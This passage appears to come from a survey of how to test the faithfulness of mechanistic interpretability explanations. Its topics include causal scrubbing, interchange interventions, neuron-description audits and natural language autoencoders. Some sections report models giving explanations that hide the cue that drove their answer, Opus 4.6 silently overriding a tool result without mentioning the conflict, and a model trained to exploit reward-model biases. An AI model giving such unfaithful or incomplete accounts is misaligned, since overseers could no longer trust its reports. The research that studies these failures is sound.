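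The agents' mistakes in reading their own data are more informative. When Claude Opus 5 looked for a cat feature, it sensibly tested "Copycat killer" and rejected a candidate that responded to the letters "cat". But on the Portuguese task, the same model submitted a feature that had responded more strongly to its English control sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). When GLM-5.2 looked for a clinical symptoms feature, it treated as negligible a response of 70.25 to a medical history that mentioned no symptoms.

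Other agents do have the missing tool. The one in *From Input to Output* (2026) keeps separate hypotheses about what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output, and revises them after intervening in texts where the feature is active. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) applies agents to attribution graphs. A user asks a question, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features, and the agents follow connections through the graph to answer it. On three tasks, including getting a model to reveal a word it had learned to conceal, the system matched or beat methods that don't use the graph. These results are good evidence that the answers are useful, but weaker evidence that the agents describe the path through the graph correctly, since an agent can find the hidden word and still misdescribe how the model stores it.

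Giving agents more tools doesn't always help. Barez and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues (2026), who found that agents got no clear benefit from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, the speaker argued that by 2025 the bottleneck had already moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) tests one response, an agent called MechEvalAgent that examines the code and data behind a write-up as well as the text. Across 30 pieces of research by people and AI agents, it found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. Rerunning the code would not expose an error like the faulty head ablation, because the same code would give the same wrong numbers. A reviewer would have to rewrite the ablation independently, or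 first try it on a model where the right answer is known.

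## Tests that intervene on what the explanation claims

Testing a description of a head requires an experiment whose result would be different if the description were false. Ablating the head and finding that the output gets worse is not enough, because that result is compatible with almost any description. One way to test the description is to rewrite it as a small algorithm, change a value inside the algorithm, make the corresponding change inside the model, and compare the two outputs.

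### Interchange interventions

A writer might explain the Mary and John prompt by saying, "The S-inhibition heads carry the information about which name occurs twice, and the model outputs the other name." This explanation describes an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the repeated name. We can test it with a second prompt that is identical except that Mary gives the drink. If we run the algorithm on the original prompt but set the variable to its value from the second prompt, "Mary", the algorithm outputs "John". To make the same change in the model, we run it on the original prompt but replace the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from the second prompt. If the model still prefers "Mary", the writer is wrong about the variable or about where the model stores it.

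This is an interchange intervention. The procedure is ordinary activation patching, but the explanation fixes the expected answer before anyone runs the experiment.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, build a theory of faithful interpretation on such experiments, to separate it from "just-so" stories about a network. They treat the network and the algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the central condition as

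$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The condition holds if intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state always gives the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm.

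Trained networks rarely meet this condition perfectly, so researchers report the share of swaps on which the two agree. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a general formula for this interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a single variable, it reduces to

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbb{1}\left[L(b;\, Z \leftarrow Z(s)) = H(b;\, V \leftarrow V(s))\right]$$

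Each pair in P has a base prompt b and a source prompt s. Z is the part of the network that supposedly carries the variable V, and the bracket equals 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't.

A network can give all the right answers and still fail some of these tests. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes one that is correct on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs but has an IIA of 81.25%. The four combinations make 16 ordered pairs, and each pair allows one swap for each of the algorithm's two variables, for a total of 32 swaps. The network's output differed from the algorithm's on 6 of them.

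The percentage depends on the choice of swaps, which the theory leaves open, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out. In the Mary and John example, suppose half the source prompts repeat the same name as the base prompt. The algorithm predicts no change for those pairs, so a head that does nothing would score 50% overall. It would be better to report accuracy separately for swaps that should change the answer.

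High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that an explanation puts each variable in the right place. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes this point about exact agreement between a network and an algorithm. Establishing location also requires an alignment, which assigns each variable its own set of network components. A sentence that names head 9.9 needs an alignment because the location is part of its claim.

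### Causal scrubbing

An explanation also implies that some swaps should make no difference. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) uses these swaps to test the whole explanation at once. The researcher draws the proposed mechanism as a diagram and matches each node to a part of the model.

One of its examples is a model that reads three numbers. In the proposed mechanism, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D checks whether either condition holds. The third number and part C are supposed to be irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so replacing A's activation on one input with its activation on the other should be harmless. The same replacement should be harmless for D, because at least one condition holds for each input. It is not allowed for B, because 6 is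 greater than 3 and 0 isn't. C's activation can come from any input.

The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many permitted replacements as it can in the same run, choosing the inputs at random. In one experiment, a single run combined activations from up to 51 inputs. If the proposed mechanism is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. They proposed that two heads check that the sequence starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and that a third head checks the nesting. When they specified how the first two heads get their information, the model kept 88% of its performance. It kept 84% when they specified this for the third head instead, and 72% when they specified it for all three.

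This drop is expected because a more detailed explanation allows more replacements. A writer can therefore improve the score by claiming less. For example, "The model somehow checks the parentheses" allows no replacements inside the model, so it would score 100%. Causal scrubbing percentages are useful for comparing explanations only if the explanations are about equally specific.

The method was more informative about induction heads in a model with two attention layers. The familiar one-sentence description, that the head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts what came next, recovered only 35% of the model's performance. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by revising the account so that the head compares three consecutive tokens instead of one, adding routes through the first layer, and treating three first-layer heads separately.

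A false explanation can still pass causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which one a component detects. Mahale's prompts would have this problem because they all put the indirect object first, so "copies the first name" and "copies the name that isn't repeated" permit the same replacements. Redwood Research also warn that an incomplete explanation can look complete if it leaves out components that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers.

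Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later commented that the metric was still by far the most reasonable one, but that its poor results had helped convince the team to give up interpretability. Shlegeris now considers faithful explanations of realistic models infeasible and would judge methods by their usefulness on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that the tests had worked well on toy models, including one for modular arithmetic. The low scores count against the explanations tested, but they don't show that a narrower claim about one head must fail.

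### Testing descriptions of neurons

The tests so far need an explanation in the form of a diagram or an algorithm. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to explanations written as ordinary phrases. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and to compute a simulation score for each description. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% whose descriptions scored at least 0.8.

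They began by observing the neurons. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit it, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also checked whether texts that activated the neuron fit the description. On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the examples that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the examples that activated a neuron fit its description. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

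A description can get a high simulation score despite such errors because Bills and colleagues tested each description on only ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but whose description is "2000 and 2001". If 0.1% of texts contain "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts would reveal the mistake is about 0.5%.

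The second test was an interchange intervention. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers used similar tasks on numbers, verb tenses and capitals, and swapped the activations of groups of neurons selected by GPT-4's descriptions. On most tasks, these groups had about as much effect as random groups of the same size. Neurons selected by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the tasks could detect one. The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron's activation changed the model's answer.

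The observations show that many descriptions are wrong about when a neuron is active. The swaps are evidence against the stronger claim that the model uses the neuron to represent the concept. A description such as "years from the 1980s" could be accurate without implying that stronger claim.

Vague wording made some of the descriptions hard to test. More than 30% of the full set contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Huang and colleagues suggest writing descriptions in a programming language instead. A less drastic remedy would be to add a few examples that the description includes and a few that it excludes.

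Researchers have since moved from single neurons to features and groups of features, and Birardi and Paulo's entity swaps are a more successful test of the same kind. *CAuSE* (2025), a method for explaining multimodal classifiers in words, uses interchange interventions in training, with a loss that penalises differences between two networks' outputs after matching swaps in both. This encourages the networks to work alike, but researchers would still need to test whether a particular sentence is true.

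### When any algorithm fits any network

An explanation can only fail these tests if the translation between network and algorithm is restricted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without restrictions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
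- every layer retains enough information to identify the input
- some activation in every layer can produce each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network solves the task

The second and third assumptions show why such a match is possible. A sufficiently flexible translation can identify the whole prompt from the activations, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and write back an activation that produces that output. The match then results from the translation and hardly depends on the network's own mechanism.

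Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice. They took a simple algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI), with one variable for which of the two names is repeated, and trained flexible non-linear translations between it and Pythia models. The translations reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer translation scored almost perfectly throughout the model's training, although the model only started to learn the task around step 3,000.

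One reply is to restrict which translations are allowed. Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a permitted class of translations, and linear ones are a common choice. In a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, no group of neurons matched the algorithm directly, but rotating the activation space, which is a linear translation, revealed a match. Geiger and colleagues also note that no pretrained large language model was then known to have a causal variable that required a non-linear translation, though there were examples in small recurrent networks.

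Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this. On IOI, the accuracy of linear translations rose during training along with the model's performance. But the researchers say they can't formally justify preferring linear translations for this reason. Even linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model, so the translations may have learned some of the task.

Testing on new cases is a more convincing safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear translation no longer worked. The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that one learned from limited data will work on new prompts.

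The objection is also weaker when there is no translation to learn, as when researchers replace the entire output of head 9.9. The risk grows when they train a direction, choose among many groups of features, or try several strengths until a swap succeeds. They should make those choices on one set of prompts and report results on another.

An example from Geiger and colleagues shows why the choice of translation matters for the wording. Two small circuits decide whether two pairs show the same relation. In the first circuit, one unit checks whether the first pair matches, another checks the second pair, and a third compares the results. In the second circuit, one unit checks the first pair, another computes the final answer from all four inputs, and the last copies that answer. A one-to-one relabelling of states turns the second circuit into the first. If any translation is allowed, "one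 part of the circuit checks the second pair" would be true of both circuits, though most readers would call it false of the second.

Even with a restricted translation, several explanations may pass. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment between a network and a given algorithm need not be unique, just as a search can return several circuits for one behaviour. Sometimes the explanations are compatible. For example, a network that checks both pairs and then compares them also fits the less detailed description "it checks the first pair, then works out the rest". Two explanations conflict only if they predict different results for some intervention, which is the one to run. If no available experiment can distinguish them, the writer should state only what they have in common.

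### A cue that models don't mention

A swap can move the output in the predicted direction for a reason unrelated to the explanation. Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied this in *What Would Falsify It?*, using a setting where the cause of the answer was known. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. The models then had to explain their answers.

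In the three main models, the cue raised the rate of choosing X by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet in three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of explanations attributed the answer to the cue. The cue might still have influenced how the model wrote the explanation without being mentioned, so Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence of this inside the models with three common methods. Each method gave a promising result, but in the three main models none of these results held up when checked against its control.

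The first method was to look for a few components with a large effect on the explanation. On one subset of questions, the top components had 2.42 times the effect of random ones of the same type. On an independent subset, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2. Such components may affect the explanation only because they matter for writing fluent text.

Another method copied activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained. This changed the explanation readout by 0.194. But activations from a run that cued a different wrong option changed it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run rather than from which option was cued.

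The main experiment used a direction in the model's activations from which one could recover the cued option almost perfectly. Eftekharizadeh erased the component along this direction, or replaced it with its value under a different cue, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. On this scale, 100% means the edit had as much effect as changing the cue itself.

| Model | Increase in the cued answer | Explanations naming the cue | Result of editing the cue direction |
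|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% | no detectable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% | about 0.01% when replaced |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% | 0.28% when erased, mostly matched by scrambled labels |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | at most 1.8% | 0.047% when replaced, passes the test |

The result for Llama-3.2-3B looked the most convincing, but it failed a control test. Erasing the cue direction had a clearly larger effect than erasing a random direction with similar geometry. But when Eftekharizadeh used the same procedure to fit a direction to scrambled cue labels, erasing that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. To pass, this share had to be below 50%, including statistical uncertainty, under a rule fixed in advance. The full effect was also only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue, so erasing the direction barely changed the explanation.

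Llama-3.2-1B passed on replacement but not on erasure. However, the replacement changed the model's state roughly three times as much as the scrambled control did and about twelve times as much as the random one, and a larger edit could have a larger effect whatever it represents. The test also kept the answer under discussion fixed at X, so changing the cue to another option made the cue disagree with that answer. The model might have responded to this disagreement rather than to the option named.

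The models may still use the cue when they write explanations. The edits affected one position and one direction, and Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these methods did not show the cue influencing the explanations.

The controls would be useful for circuit explanations too. They compare the effect of the intended intervention, I_C, with that of a matched one, I_0, that lacks the relevant information:

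$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

For a patch, the matched intervention takes activations from a prompt where the variable has another value, which separates the effect of that particular value from the generic effect of patching. For a learned direction, it uses a direction fitted to scrambled labels, because the fitting procedure can produce an effect on its own. In both cases, researchers should measure how much each edit changes the activations. Erasing two directions of the same length can change the activations by different amounts, because each erasure removes however much of the activation lies along that direction.

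### Testing one sentence about IOI

With these controls, the example sentence about GPT-2 small can be broken down into experiments:

> When a prompt contains two names and repeats one, GPT-2 small predicts the other. This happens because the S-inhibition heads turn head 9.9's attention away from the repeated name, and head 9.9 copies the name it attends to. Head 9.9 accounts for about 17% of the effect.

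The tests below use the original Mary and John prompt and a corrupted version in which Mary gives the drink. The percentage range is only an example, but a researcher should choose a range before seeing the results.

| Claim | Prediction | Intervention | Control | Failing result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 9.9 takes part | its clean output restores some preference for "Mary" | patch it into the corrupted run | other heads in layer 9, and random edits of the same size | the controls restore as much |
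| It accounts for about 17% | recovery is between 14% and 20% on new prompts | repeat the patch with new names | output of 9.9 from a prompt about two other people | recovery is outside the range, or the control gives most of it |
| It copies the name it attends to | a different name at that position gets the boost instead | replace the value it reads at "Mary" with one from a prompt with "Anna" there | a value from another sentence with "Mary" there | "Anna" gets no boost, or the control changes the output as much |
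| S-inhibition heads redirect its attention | reversing their signal moves its attention to "John" | patch the path from these heads to 9.9's query, using the corrupted prompt | the same path from another sentence that repeats "John" | attention stays on "Mary", or moves as much in the control |
| This holds whenever one of two names repeats | the other predictions hold on all such prompts | repeat the tests with both name orders and new sentence patterns | groups of prompts with equally strong preferences | the predictions fail for one order or pattern |

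The control for the 17% could change the sentence considerably. In the corrupted run, head 9.9 presumably promotes "John". Replacing its output with one from a prompt about Tom and Anna would remove that support for "John" and so raise the logit difference, without adding any information about Mary. If this alone recovered 8%, only about 9 of the 17 percentage points would depend on the name "Mary". The patch would still recover 17%, but "copies Mary" would explain only about half of that.

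To test the copying claim, researchers should measure both the final output and head 9.9's direct contribution to each name's logit. Later heads could partly cancel a change in that contribution, so a correct description of 9.9 could appear to fail if researchers measured only the output.

Patching from another source prompt could make the claim about the S-inhibition heads more precise. In "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", the repeated name is different but occupies the same position as "John". If patching from this prompt leaves head 9.9's attention on "Mary", the S-inhibition heads mainly signal which position to avoid, and "away from the repeated name" should become "away from the position of the repeated name". This result is likely because the position signal had a much larger effect than the name signal in Wang and colleagues' estimates.

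The sentence is more likely to fail the test of scope, at least in part, than any of the other tests. Franco and colleagues found different signals for the two name orders, so a patch that works between two prompts with the same order may not work between prompts with different orders.

All these tests take "because" to mean only that 9.9 contributes to the answer, not that the model would fail without it.

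### A proposed comparison of writers

Tests like these evaluate one sentence at a time. To compare how faithful explanations from templates, language models and agents are, researchers could measure how well a reader can predict the results of new interventions from each text. The following design is a proposal, not a published study.

Every writer would receive the same circuit and table of results. The researchers would hold back some interventions, such as patches between prompts the writers had never seen and ablations of combinations they had no results for. Readers, who could be people or language models, would see one explanation and a neutral description of each intervention. They would predict whether the studied model's preference for the right answer would rise, fall or stay about the same, and the researchers would compare these predictions with the actual results.

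Two controls are essential. Some readers would get no explanation, because general knowledge of transformers may be enough for some predictions. Others would get a shuffled explanation, which the same writer wrote about a different circuit, with the component names changed to match. If readers are right 72% of the time with the real explanation, 66% with the shuffled one and 60% with none, the real explanation appears to help by 12 points. But 6 of those points come from something other than its description of this circuit, perhaps from general hints about how heads behave.

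An agent that can run experiments has an advantage unrelated to writing, so the comparison should include agents restricted to the shared table and report unrestricted agents separately. Another group of readers should receive the table itself, to show whether putting it into words adds or loses information.

To rule out recall from memory, the study should use new circuits instead of IOI, including some with known roles, like those in InterpBench. Language models used as readers should come from a different developer than those used as writers. If a writer produces several drafts and keeps the best, the selection must use different interventions from those in the final test.

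The interventions should cover all five kinds of claim and include many that have no effect, so that readers can't do well by always predicting a drop. Readers should also be able to answer that the text gives no basis for a prediction. Reporting those answers separately would distinguish a short, accurate template from a longer text that covers more but is sometimes wrong.

The study would have to be fairly large. With 200 independent predictions per writer and accuracy around 70%, a difference of less than about 9 points between two writers could easily be due to chance. Predictions about the same circuit are not fully independent, so adding circuits would help more than adding questions about each one.

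A text could still score well while containing a false sentence that no prediction depends on, such as the remark that a head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense". Removing one sentence at a time and repeating the test would show which sentences help readers. The writer would need to test the others directly, with tests like the ones for head 9.9, or leave them out.

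## Explanations written without circuit analysis

Most explanations people get from a language model involve no circuit analysis. The user asks why the model gave an answer, and the model writes a reply. Researchers have compared some of these replies with the model's internals. They have also trained models to describe activations without first finding a circuit. The errors in both kinds of text help show what a writer gains from circuit results.

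### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The attribution graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer and ends in a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the one, then add the tens. The graph for the 95 in this conversation contained the same features as before, so the different prompt does not explain the mismatch. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to add by a different process.

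Claude's explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9, but it is doubtful that the model carries the one. The feature for 6 + 9 also helps Claude complete a journal citation with the year 1995, which it gets by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959. When researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 + 9, the year changed to 1998. This does not show whether Claude carries the one, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a one, so the school method would also give 1998.

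A better test would patch in the last-digit signal from 31 + 52, where nothing is carried. If Claude uses this signal to carry the one, the answer should change from 95 to 83. If it combines a rough estimate of the sum with a last digit, the answer should be 93, the number ending in 3 that is closest to 92.

The graph is also an imperfect standard, because it traces computation in the replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues use in place of the original. Every method of checking self-explanations depends on some interpretation of the model's internals, which can also be wrong.

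### Comparing patching effects

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, use activation patching to judge whether an explanation is faithful. They assume that a faithful explanation depends on the same internal activations as the answer it explains.

The model first answers a question and then explains its answer. Yeo and colleagues change a few words so that a different answer becomes right, for example by replacing "parents" with "action" in "What kind of parents make the happiest child?" They then restore the original activations at one token position and layer at a time. This produces one table of effects on the answer, C_a, and another on the explanation, C_e, averaged over the explanation's tokens. Their score, causal faithfulness, is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

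$$\text{CaF} = \frac{C_a \cdot C_e}{\lVert C_a \rVert \, \lVert C_e \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the effects follow the same pattern, whatever their size. If two positions affect the answer by 0.6 and 0.2 and the explanation by 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 1.

They tested six Gemma-2 models on 100 examples from each of three datasets:

| Model | Commonsense questions | Inference between sentences | Illogical statements |
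|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.06 |
| 2B chat | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 9B | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 9B chat | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 27B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 27B chat | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The chat version scored higher than the base version every time. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the base models' prompts included three worked examples and the chat models' had none.

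The bigger problem is that the score does not account for what the explanation claims. On the question about parents, the 27B base model wrote that the other options are related to parents but "loving couple best describes parents", which scored 0.70. The chat version's more sensible explanation, that a loving couple provides a supportive home, scored 0.56. Both explanations are about families, and neither makes any claim about how the model chose its answer. Any text about the same question would probably depend on some of the same words, so scoring a deliberately false explanation of the same answer would be a useful control.

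### Looking for the concepts an explanation names

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, criticise patching comparisons for this reason and instead check the content of the explanation. For example, a model asked for the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona* should identify Ingmar Bergman and then answer Sweden. A second language model extracts the intermediate name from the first model's explanation, and the researchers then look for that name in the first model's hidden states.

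To read those states they use Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a different prompt and has a language model put it into words. Their general score is the share of an explanation's p concepts that turn out to matter internally:

$$F(x,e) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbb{1}\left[I(c_i) > 0\right]$$

I is the importance of concept c_i according to the chosen reading method. A two-step question has one intermediate concept, so the score is 1 if the name appears in at least one of the decoded states and 0 if it does not. An explanation that names the wrong director can therefore be faithful, as long as the hidden states point to the same wrong person. These are the results on questions built from Wikidata:

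| Model | Questions answered correctly | Correct intermediate name found internally, right answers | Faithful explanations, right answers | Faithful explanations, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.1% | 48.3% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.6% | 58.5% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 22.3% | 64.9% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

Even when the models answered correctly, Patchscopes failed to find the correct intermediate name in 35% to 52% of cases. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes take a shortcut straight from the film to the country. Patchscopes may also have missed names that were there, in which case some faithful explanations count as unfaithful. Unfaithful explanations can also count as faithful, because a name can be present in the hidden states without contributing to the answer.

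A second version of the test, for text classification, addresses that last problem by subtracting each concept's direction from the model's activations and measuring the change in the probability of the model's answer. For correctly classified news articles, faithfulness ranged from 55% to 96% across the four models and did not improve steadily with size. The formula as printed counts a removal as a success when it makes the answer more likely, which is presumably a sign error. The test also requires only a nonzero effect, so removing an irrelevant direction might sometimes pass.

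### The reader's own knowledge

A language model that explains activations can also draw on facts it learned in training. If an activation reveals only that the text is about *Persona*, the explaining model can add "Bergman" from its training, and the explanation will look faithful even if the model under study took the shortcut.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how often this happens. They call information privileged if one can get it from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They tested two verbalisers, Patchscopes and LIT, which are language models that turn activations into text. LIT is trained to answer questions about activations.

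One benchmark from earlier work asks verbalisers questions such as which currency a country uses. The verbalisers LIT and Patchscopes averaged 64% and 38% on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The same Llama model also averaged 64% when given only the input text, without the activations. The benchmark therefore cannot show that a verbaliser extracts any information from activations beyond what is in that text.

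For a stricter test, they invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained the target model on their biographies. The target learned these facts, but both verbalisers scored 0% when asked to read them from its activations. They then reversed the setup, so that the verbaliser had learned about the invented world and the target had not. LIT's answers now matched the invented facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of these matches were lucky guesses. Still, the target knew none of the answers, so the verbaliser must have supplied them.

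### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a verbaliser that learns without labelled answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model being studied. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone. The verbaliser gets a higher reward the closer this prediction is to the original activation.

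Nothing in this objective requires readable English. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to this style. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

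Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The first stage of training reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The strongest evidence that the texts relate to the model's behaviour comes from editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the text for the activation at the line break suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, along with related words, then rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and about half the completions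 ended in "mouse" or "house" as intended. Replacing the model's activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in Claude Haiku 3.5 when they used the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

That edit contained the word "mouse", so it might simply have made the word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 was supposed to give an odd number, but its system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and applied the difference at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random edit. The effect is delicate, as the original behaviour did not replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

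Many individual claims in the texts are false. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the verbaliser reported the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Claims about the general theme are right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be right. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

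### Why good reconstruction does not make each sentence true

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation it should rebuild. A sentence can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

Suppose a verbaliser described an activation in the Mary and John prompt as "John has appeared twice, and the model is lowering John's score." The first clause might be enough to find the right region of activation space, but the second repeats GPT-5's mistake about the S-inhibition heads. Correcting that mistake would improve the reconstruction score only if the new wording happened to bring the rebuilt vector closer to the original.

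Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim hurts reconstruction more than deleting a false one. This gives some reason to trust the score, though the trend is noisy. Deleting false claims on a related topic also hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, as one would expect if claims close to the subject help reconstruction even when they are false. All the deleted claims were about the input text, and nobody can run the same comparison on claims about the model's reasoning without first knowing which are true.

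Šekrst and Geld also offer a weaker reading of the reward experiment. The edit shows that the activation affects the choice of number, but not that the activation is a belief about rewards. Editing a representation of the instructions, or a simple tendency towards even numbers, could have the same effect.

Newer experiments show that explanations can become less useful even as reconstruction improves. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained several versions of these autoencoders for Qwen3-8B. Scores on every test improved in the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the texts became less informative about when a book was written or which technique the model might be using on a maths problem. The researchers suspect that other information displaces these details because they contribute too little to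 reconstruction.

They also tried directly rewarding true claims about the text. Using this reward in a short final phase of training made the claims substantially more accurate. When they used it throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is hard to mark as false.

### Do these texts contain privileged information?

The results for Patchscopes and LIT may not apply to natural language autoencoders, which learn from far more activations. Bazzani and Mossing have some evidence in favour of these autoencoders. When they asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language, it did better with the verbaliser's descriptions of four to eight activations than with the text itself, for almost every wording of the question.

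That improves on asking the model, but it does not show where the knowledge comes from. The verbaliser is a retrained copy of Qwen, so it might recover part of the text and draw its own conclusions. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this text inversion the usual objection to reading activations in natural language. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges a related limit in its own setup, where the verbaliser and the monitored model start from the same base model and share its expectations.

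*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers a cleaner test, using models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. It subtracts the original model's activations from the retrained model's and verbalises the difference, which recovers the secret word for most of the models. Subtraction should remove much of what both models represent about the text, so text inversion is a less likely explanation for this result.

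### A description of one activation is not a circuit

Even a true description of an activation covers only one layer at one token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their method cannot currently show how representations combine across layers or which algorithm the model implements. What the descriptions mention also depends on the layer. In a Claude model trained to exploit a reward model's biases, descriptions from a layer near the middle mentioned reward-model bias, while those from two-thirds of the way through did not.

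In one of their cases, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's texts suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and was using that answer rather than the tool's. This is a claim about the mechanism that produced the final answer, and describing a single activation can't establish it. The researchers therefore turned to an attribution graph, which supported the account with a slight correction: the model attended to both numbers, though more strongly to its own.

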